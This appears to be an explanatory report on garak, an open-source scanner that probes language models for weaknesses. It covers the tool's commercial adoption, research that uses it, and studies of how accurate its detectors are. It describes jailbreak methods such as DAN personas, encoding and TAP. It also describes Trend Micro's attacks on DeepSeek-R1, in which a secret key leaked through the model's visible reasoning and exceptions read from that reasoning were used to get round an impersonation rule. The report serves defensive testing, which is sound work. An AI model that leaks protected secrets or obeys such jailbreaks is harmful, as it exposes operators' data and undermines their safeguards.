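In Red Hat's design, one program generates hostile prompts in several categories of harm. The garak harness then tries to jailbreak the customer's model with increasingly complex methods, and NeMo Guardrails intercepts harmful output before it reaches users. Another program lets the customer run the whole sequence with a single command and repeat it whenever the model changes. TrustyAI publishes the package that connects garak to OpenShift AI, the part of Red Hat's platform that runs models. The package includes tests grouped by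 the OWASP and AVID categories and can measure how well a filter works.

Red Hat's issue tracker contains a request for a version of garak that people could install and run by itself. At the time, Red Hat customers could get garak only as one component of a larger system. The request has critical priority, and its writer argued that field staff, security engineers and customers all needed the standalone version. People inside Red Hat evidently expected demand for garak, though the entry includes no user numbers.

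Red Hat and NVIDIA also sell a joint product, Red Hat AI Factory with NVIDIA, so Red Hat had a commercial reason to choose an NVIDIA-backed scanner over a rival. Even so, Red Hat wrote software around garak and ships it to customers, which is a much greater commitment than recommending the tool in an article. Derczynski's contribution is the scanner, and the harness is Red Hat's work.

Derczynski and colleagues state on garak's website that many companies have built successful products on it, but they name none. Subho Majumdar's company, vijil, is an obvious candidate because his part in the garak paper ties it to garak's development, but that does not establish that vijil's product contains garak. NVIDIA lists ActiveFence, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Trend Micro as companies that are building its safety tools into their products, but it doesn't mention garak when describing what each one does,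 so counting them as garak users could overstate its use.

### Security tests and research

In March 2025, the security company Trend Micro published the results of running garak against DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows users its reasoning before it answers. Trend Micro compared attacks with six different goals. Attacks aimed at stealing sensitive data or getting unsafe output, such as code that another program might run, succeeded more often than those aimed at toxic text, jailbreaks, model theft or invented software packages.

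Trend Micro suspected that the visible reasoning was responsible but said it needed more research to be sure. Its clearest evidence came from attacks that its researchers wrote themselves. In one, they put a secret key in the model's hidden instructions and told the model not to reveal it. The model left the key out of its final answer but had already written it in its reasoning. In another, they asked the model about its rule against impersonating people, read the exceptions in its reasoning and used them to get round the rule. Trend Micro advised companies to strip the reasoning from replies before users see them. The handwritten attacks support this advice better than the study's garak scan does.

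Academic researchers use garak to measure how well models resist attacks. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compares models that reason before answering with models that don't. The researchers ran 35 probes from seven categories three times on each model, for 210 pairs of model and probe, which implies six models. They also used garak's detectors to determine whether each attack had worked, so any detector errors affect the comparison. Seventeen of the 35 probes are versions of the "do anything now" jailbreak. The results by category are therefore more informative than a plain average over all the probes, which would give that one jailbreak nearly half the weight.

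*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compares its own method of finding what models do badly with garak. That method doesn't cover jailbreaks, so the researchers hand-picked the 11 of garak's 33 probe categories that they could fairly compare. The paper has little to do with security, but it shows that researchers treat garak as an established way to look for weaknesses.

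### Tutorials, mentions and popularity

Most of the other evidence comes from people explaining how to use garak or recommending it. Aracan (2026) wrote *Red team your AI model with garak*, a beginner's guide, for Red Hat in September. It is for a team that has just launched an internal chatbot and wants to use hardware it already owns to test whether anyone can jailbreak it.

The Databricks tutorial, Warnecke's *AI Security in Action*, is more detailed. Warnecke connected garak to a model hosted on Databricks and ran 15 "do anything now" attacks, one of which worked on all five tries. He used garak's general-purpose connector, which works with almost any model on the web, so Databricks had not built garak into its service. He recommended making scans a routine part of releasing software, but warned that a low success rate does not mean a model is immune and that someone often has to check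 the reported hits by hand.

Cisco's study of exposed AI servers is even weaker evidence of garak's use. Cisco looked for computers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models, that anyone on the internet could use without a password. It found 1,139, of which 214 had a model ready to answer. Its researchers checked for access by sending a harmless test question, and did not report running garak or promptfoo. They mentioned the two only as tools that somebody could use to find weaknesses in such a server, which is closer to a warning than a recommendation. Wikipedia's article on garak nevertheless cites the study as an example of a company using and recommending the tool. That article has carried a notice that a major contributor may be closely connected to its subject.

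Some of the broadest claims about garak's use come from its developers, who were in a position to know who was using it but also had an interest in promoting it. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in the listing for their DEF CON session that NVIDIA, Microsoft and a range of start-ups were already using garak to assess models. NVIDIA's own documents support the claim about NVIDIA. The garak-inspired tests in Microsoft's PyRIT are firm evidence that its engineers studied garak, but not that they used it to assess models. The listing also called garak the top-ranked tool for LLM security on Hacker News, a technology forum, and garak's website describes it as constantly recommended as an industry standard.

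GitHub stars and download counts also don't show whether anyone read a garak report, fixed a fault or delayed a launch because of it. Starring a project bookmarks it and takes almost no effort. A download may come from a student following a tutorial, or from an automated system that reinstalls garak every time it runs.

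## How far a garak scan can be trusted

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define the attack success rate (ASR) in a way that makes the detector's part in it explicit:

ASR(E) = (1/N) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, M(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and E is the detector, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one.

To find out how much the choice of detector matters, they run two detectors over the same replies and calculate the share on which the two disagree:

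D = (1/N) Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

Here yᵢ is the reply, and the term after the sum sign is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. D doesn't show which detector is right. It can be much larger than the gap between the two success rates, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the success rates but not in D.

A detector can report a nearly correct attack success rate while mislabelling many individual replies. Suppose that 30 of 100 replies are real failures, and that the detector catches 21 of them, misses nine and wrongly flags 14 harmless replies. It reports a success rate of 35%, only five points too high, but it has mislabelled 23 replies. If it had wrongly flagged nine harmless replies instead of 14, the reported rate would have been exactly right, even though 18 labels would still have been wrong. An engineer who wants to fix the model has to work from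 the individual hits, and in the first case 14 of the 35 hits are false alarms.

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct the reported failure rate. If a detector catches 70% of real failures and wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies, a true failure rate of p produces a reported rate of 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p). A reported rate of 0.35 therefore corresponds to a true rate of 0.3. But the correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and it works only if the error rates hold for the model under test. Derczynski and colleagues warned in the garak paper that the rates may not hold. New models produce new kinds of output, so a precise measurement might require people to label replies from each model.

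### Fujitsu's comparison of four scanners

Researchers at Fujitsu measured such errors in 2024, in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. They compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard's open-source scanner and CyberSecEval, a Meta test suite that focuses on code. The targets were Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The scanners sent about 5,000 prompts in all, and the researchers labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the detectors.

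garak had the widest coverage, with nearly 4,000 of the prompts. It also reported the highest success rates overall, from about 20% for prompts that invite a model to continue a biased text to nearly 70% for requests for harmful code. But its detectors misjudged up to 37% of cases when detecting successful attacks, which the researchers converted to a 26-point margin of error. That worst case came from the continuation prompts on Command R, where garak reported a success rate of 23%. The margin was larger than the rate itself.

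The researchers concluded that garak's attacks were of the highest quality. The success rates are weak evidence for this, because each scanner scored its own attacks. For jailbreaks, garak's rate was higher than CyberSecEval's on three models and lower on Llama 3, but the error margins overlap on all four. For code, garak's lead is larger than the error margins on three of the four models. However, garak's code prompts are requests for malware, while CyberSecEval's tests include some for whether a model reproduces insecure programming habits. A scanner that uses easier requests, or counts more replies as successful attacks, will report a higher rate without having better attacks.

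The researchers also included examples of the errors. In one garak jailbreak, the model took on the requested persona and began its reply "ANTI-DAN here!" The detector searched for the name followed by a colon, so it marked the reply as safe. LLM judges also made mistakes. One attack asked for an ordinary answer and a jailbroken answer to a question about hiding one's tracks online. The model refused in the first but gave advice in the second. The judge identified the advice but rated the whole reply safe because it contained a refusal.

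PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on LLM judges, had smaller errors overall. The study used garak 0.9.0.14, which predates garak's own LLM judge, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### The 2026 test of garak's detectors

Erez and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, published a more detailed study in March 2026. They used garak 0.13.2 to scan Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with 25 categories of attack and up to 100 prompts in each. Garak's built-in detectors were mostly fixed rules (82%). They compared the default detectors with an LLM judge, Grok-4.1, on the same replies. They then had GPT-5.2 label the replies without access to the earlier verdicts, and used its labels as the reference.

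The study covers about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. The number of distinct replies must be much smaller, because the researchers scanned each model three times with its randomness set to zero.

In 22 of the 25 categories, the default detectors and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies. In six categories they disagreed on more than half. Across the 22 categories, the default detectors matched the reference labels 72% of the time and the judge 89%. The averages conceal large differences:

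| Attack category | What the attack tries to obtain | Default detector | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Training data, through repeated words | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | Engagement with controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN | A "do anything now" persona | 65.7% | 92.3% |
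| Encoding | Harmful text hidden in a code | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Risk cards (lmrc) | Slurs, bullying and other harmful text | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Leak replay | Memorised text | 88.0% | 79.0% |

A score of 2% on a yes-or-no question is too low to be explained by chance errors, since reversing every label would have scored 98%. The detector and the reference model were probably using opposite, or at least very different, definitions of success. Without the three worst categories, the default detectors average about 81% and the judge about 88%, which means a few bad detectors account for much of the overall gap.

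Fixed rules beat the judge in four categories: leak replay; TAP, in which an attacking model keeps refining a jailbreak; test strings for antivirus and spam filters; and codes that control a computer terminal, where the difference was only 0.3 points. Fixed rules are good at finding exact strings, which may explain the result for the antivirus tests.

So there was no need to replace every detector. Replacing the few where the switch helped most raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan, which had been between $14 and $15. Replacing more raised accuracy to 88.6% for an added $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% when the judge replaced every detector, which added $5.25. Nearly half of the judge's input came from the latent injection category, whose prompts are unusually long. A majority vote among three LLM judges did slightly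 worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction, depending on the detector. They based that range on disagreements between Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2, so replacing fixed rules with an LLM judge would not remove it. But the method assumes that all of a detector's errors are in the same direction, so the published range is better read as an outer limit. The method would give the detector in the invented example a range of 23 points either side, although that detector's total was only five points off.

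A more basic weakness of the accuracy figures is that the reference labels came from a language model, GPT-5.2. The study's first author checked 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. That is about eight replies for each of the 25 categories, too few to confirm the result for any one category. GPT-5.2's errors were also concentrated in a few places. In the encoding attacks, it sometimes counted partly decoded text as a success, so the judge's two-point lead there is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The judge is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as GPT-5.2, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The evidence of disagreement is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer.

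Both studies come from Fujitsu and share two authors, Omer Hofman and Roman Vainshtein, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

### What garak's developers changed

garak's developers have acknowledged the problem themselves. An undated discussion on garak's GitHub site calls for a tool to test every detector on replies with known labels. A contributor answered that he was unhappy with the mitigation detector, which looks for signs that a model has declined a request, because some of its phrases seemed to allow false negatives too easily.

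The developers have since built a way to measure detectors. As garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains, precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. Their harmonic mean, called F1, determines a detector's rank. The invented detector has a precision of 21/35, or 60%, and a recall of 21/30, or 70%, which gives

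F1 = 2 × (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.65

garak's developers classify anything above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "good", so a good detector may still mislabel nearly a quarter of replies. The example results file in the documentation is dated January 2026 and gives the number of evaluated detectors as 38. The labels come partly from people and partly from groups of language models, and some detectors have no score yet. A low score for a keyword detector may also mean that the test included failures it was never designed to find.

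Later releases also added confidence intervals for success rates (version 0.14.1) and a trained classifier for refusals (0.15.0), according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools. Fujitsu's figures are for version 0.13.2, so they can't show whether either change helped.

Derczynski also added an overall score. He proposed it in August 2025 and merged it into garak in January 2026. His reason was that people without security training found it hard to judge a model from results spread over many probes, or to compare two models after fine-tuning. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sets out the calculation:

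1. For each pair of probe and detector, keep the lower of its two 1-to-5 grades, for pass rate and for Z-score.
2. Sort the pairs into tiers by the importance of the probe, and leave out tier 3 and below.
3. Take the harmonic mean of the grades in tier 1 and in tier 2.
4. Average the two means, counting tier 1 twice, and round to one decimal place.

The harmonic mean gives low grades extra weight. If four tier 1 grades are 5, 5, 5 and 1, their ordinary average is 4, but their harmonic mean is 2.5. With a tier 2 mean of 4, the overall score is (2 × 2.5 + 4)/3, or 3.0.

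In his proposal, Derczynski rejected a percentage scale because 100% would suggest that the target was fully secure, which "garak can never show". According to the documentation, relying on the score instead of the full report is "a security risk - without exceptions". Users can compare scores only when garak's version and settings are the same, and the developers expect scores to fall as new versions come out.

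garak's *FAQ* is blunter. It answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and explains that users can't meaningfully compare scores from different probes. The overall score tries to get round this by turning results into grades before averaging them, but the developers set the grade boundaries from their own experience of using garak. The calculation also has no step to correct wrong labels, so a grade from a poor detector counts as much as one from a good detector in the same tier.

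### Problems that better detectors would not solve

Even a perfect detector can judge only the replies to prompts that garak has sent. Fixed prompts also become outdated. Derczynski and colleagues point out that the prompts may end up in the data used to train new models, which would raise scores even as fewer of the prompts resemble current attacks. Rivera Campos, whose employer sells adaptive tests, argues that such tests can find conversational weaknesses that static tools miss, and Derczynski and colleagues largely agree.

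Adaptive probes still can't cover every attack. *garak: A Framework for Security Probing Large Language Models* states that nobody can know the full set of weaknesses in even one model. A clean scan therefore shows only that certain attacks failed under certain settings. If a scan reports a hit and a person confirms the failure by reading the reply, the model can certainly fail that way. Scans are better evidence that a model has a weakness than that it is safe.

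Some weaknesses are in the system around the model. The 2024 paper excluded such weaknesses, including code execution and poor access controls. Garak now has probes for agents, but their results are still based on the agents' replies. Suppose a company's support agent has permission to open every customer's file but needs only one at a time. If the agent refuses all of garak's requests for other files, the scan will be clean even though the excessive permission remains, so somebody has to check the permissions directly.

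### Whether a scan can justify deployment

Derczynski and colleagues wrote that it "would be pointless" to treat garak results as a benchmark. A benchmark needs a settled list of failures, but they argue that new weaknesses keep appearing and that the same output may be harmful in one product and acceptable in another. They think a scan should show decision-makers where a model is weak, help them write the policy for judging failures, and support people assessing the model. Derczynski, posting as leondz in *experimental feature* (2024), later proposed that garak work out a target's content policy before scanning it.

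NVIDIA packages garak as a standard component for evaluating models and recommends score thresholds for deciding whether to deploy them. A company can set a threshold for its own product without claiming that the score measures security in general, but it would have to base the threshold on its own policy and check the detectors that produce the score.

Outside critics have focused on comparisons between scores. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better. They find that many of these conclusions compare unlike things or rest on measurements of low validity. All six authors work at Microsoft, and their criticism applies as much to the company's own tool, PyRIT, as to garak.

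Promptfoo, which makes another rival scanner, agrees. Its *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* points out that researchers differ on what counts as an attempt or a success and on which prompts to use. These choices can move the reported rate by 50 percentage points or more.

Scanning the same model before and after safety training, with the same version of garak and the same settings, avoids most of these problems, but not all. Safety training can change how a model words its refusals, and a keyword detector depends on that wording, so the measured success rate could change even if the model gave away as much as before.

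The best argument for trusting automated scans comes from developers who measure their tools' errors. In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) describes how Microsoft's PyRIT team moved from string matching to LLM judges and found that the judges also made mistakes. Some flagged off-topic replies, and others missed harmful content behind a polite disclaimer. The team and outside experts spent months labelling several hundred pairs of prompts and replies. PyRIT can now show a judge's measured accuracy beside scan results, if someone has tested that combination of model, instructions and settings.

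The judge's accuracy matters even more in a multi-turn attack. PyRIT ends such an attack as soon as the judge reports success, so a false alarm can stop it before it has found a real weakness. Better measurement would help, but it would not reveal attacks that the tool never tries. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security project, has built its own scanner on garak and praises it as a pioneer. This shows that people who know the tool have confidence in it, but it does not measure garak's accuracy.

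*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, a paper by Fujitsu researchers, proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for detectors. A scanner whose detectors fell below the minimum for a type of weakness would not qualify as a test for it, however many relevant prompts the scanner contained. The default detectors in garak 0.13.2 would have failed any reasonable minimum for malware and misleading claims, based on Fujitsu's later figures.
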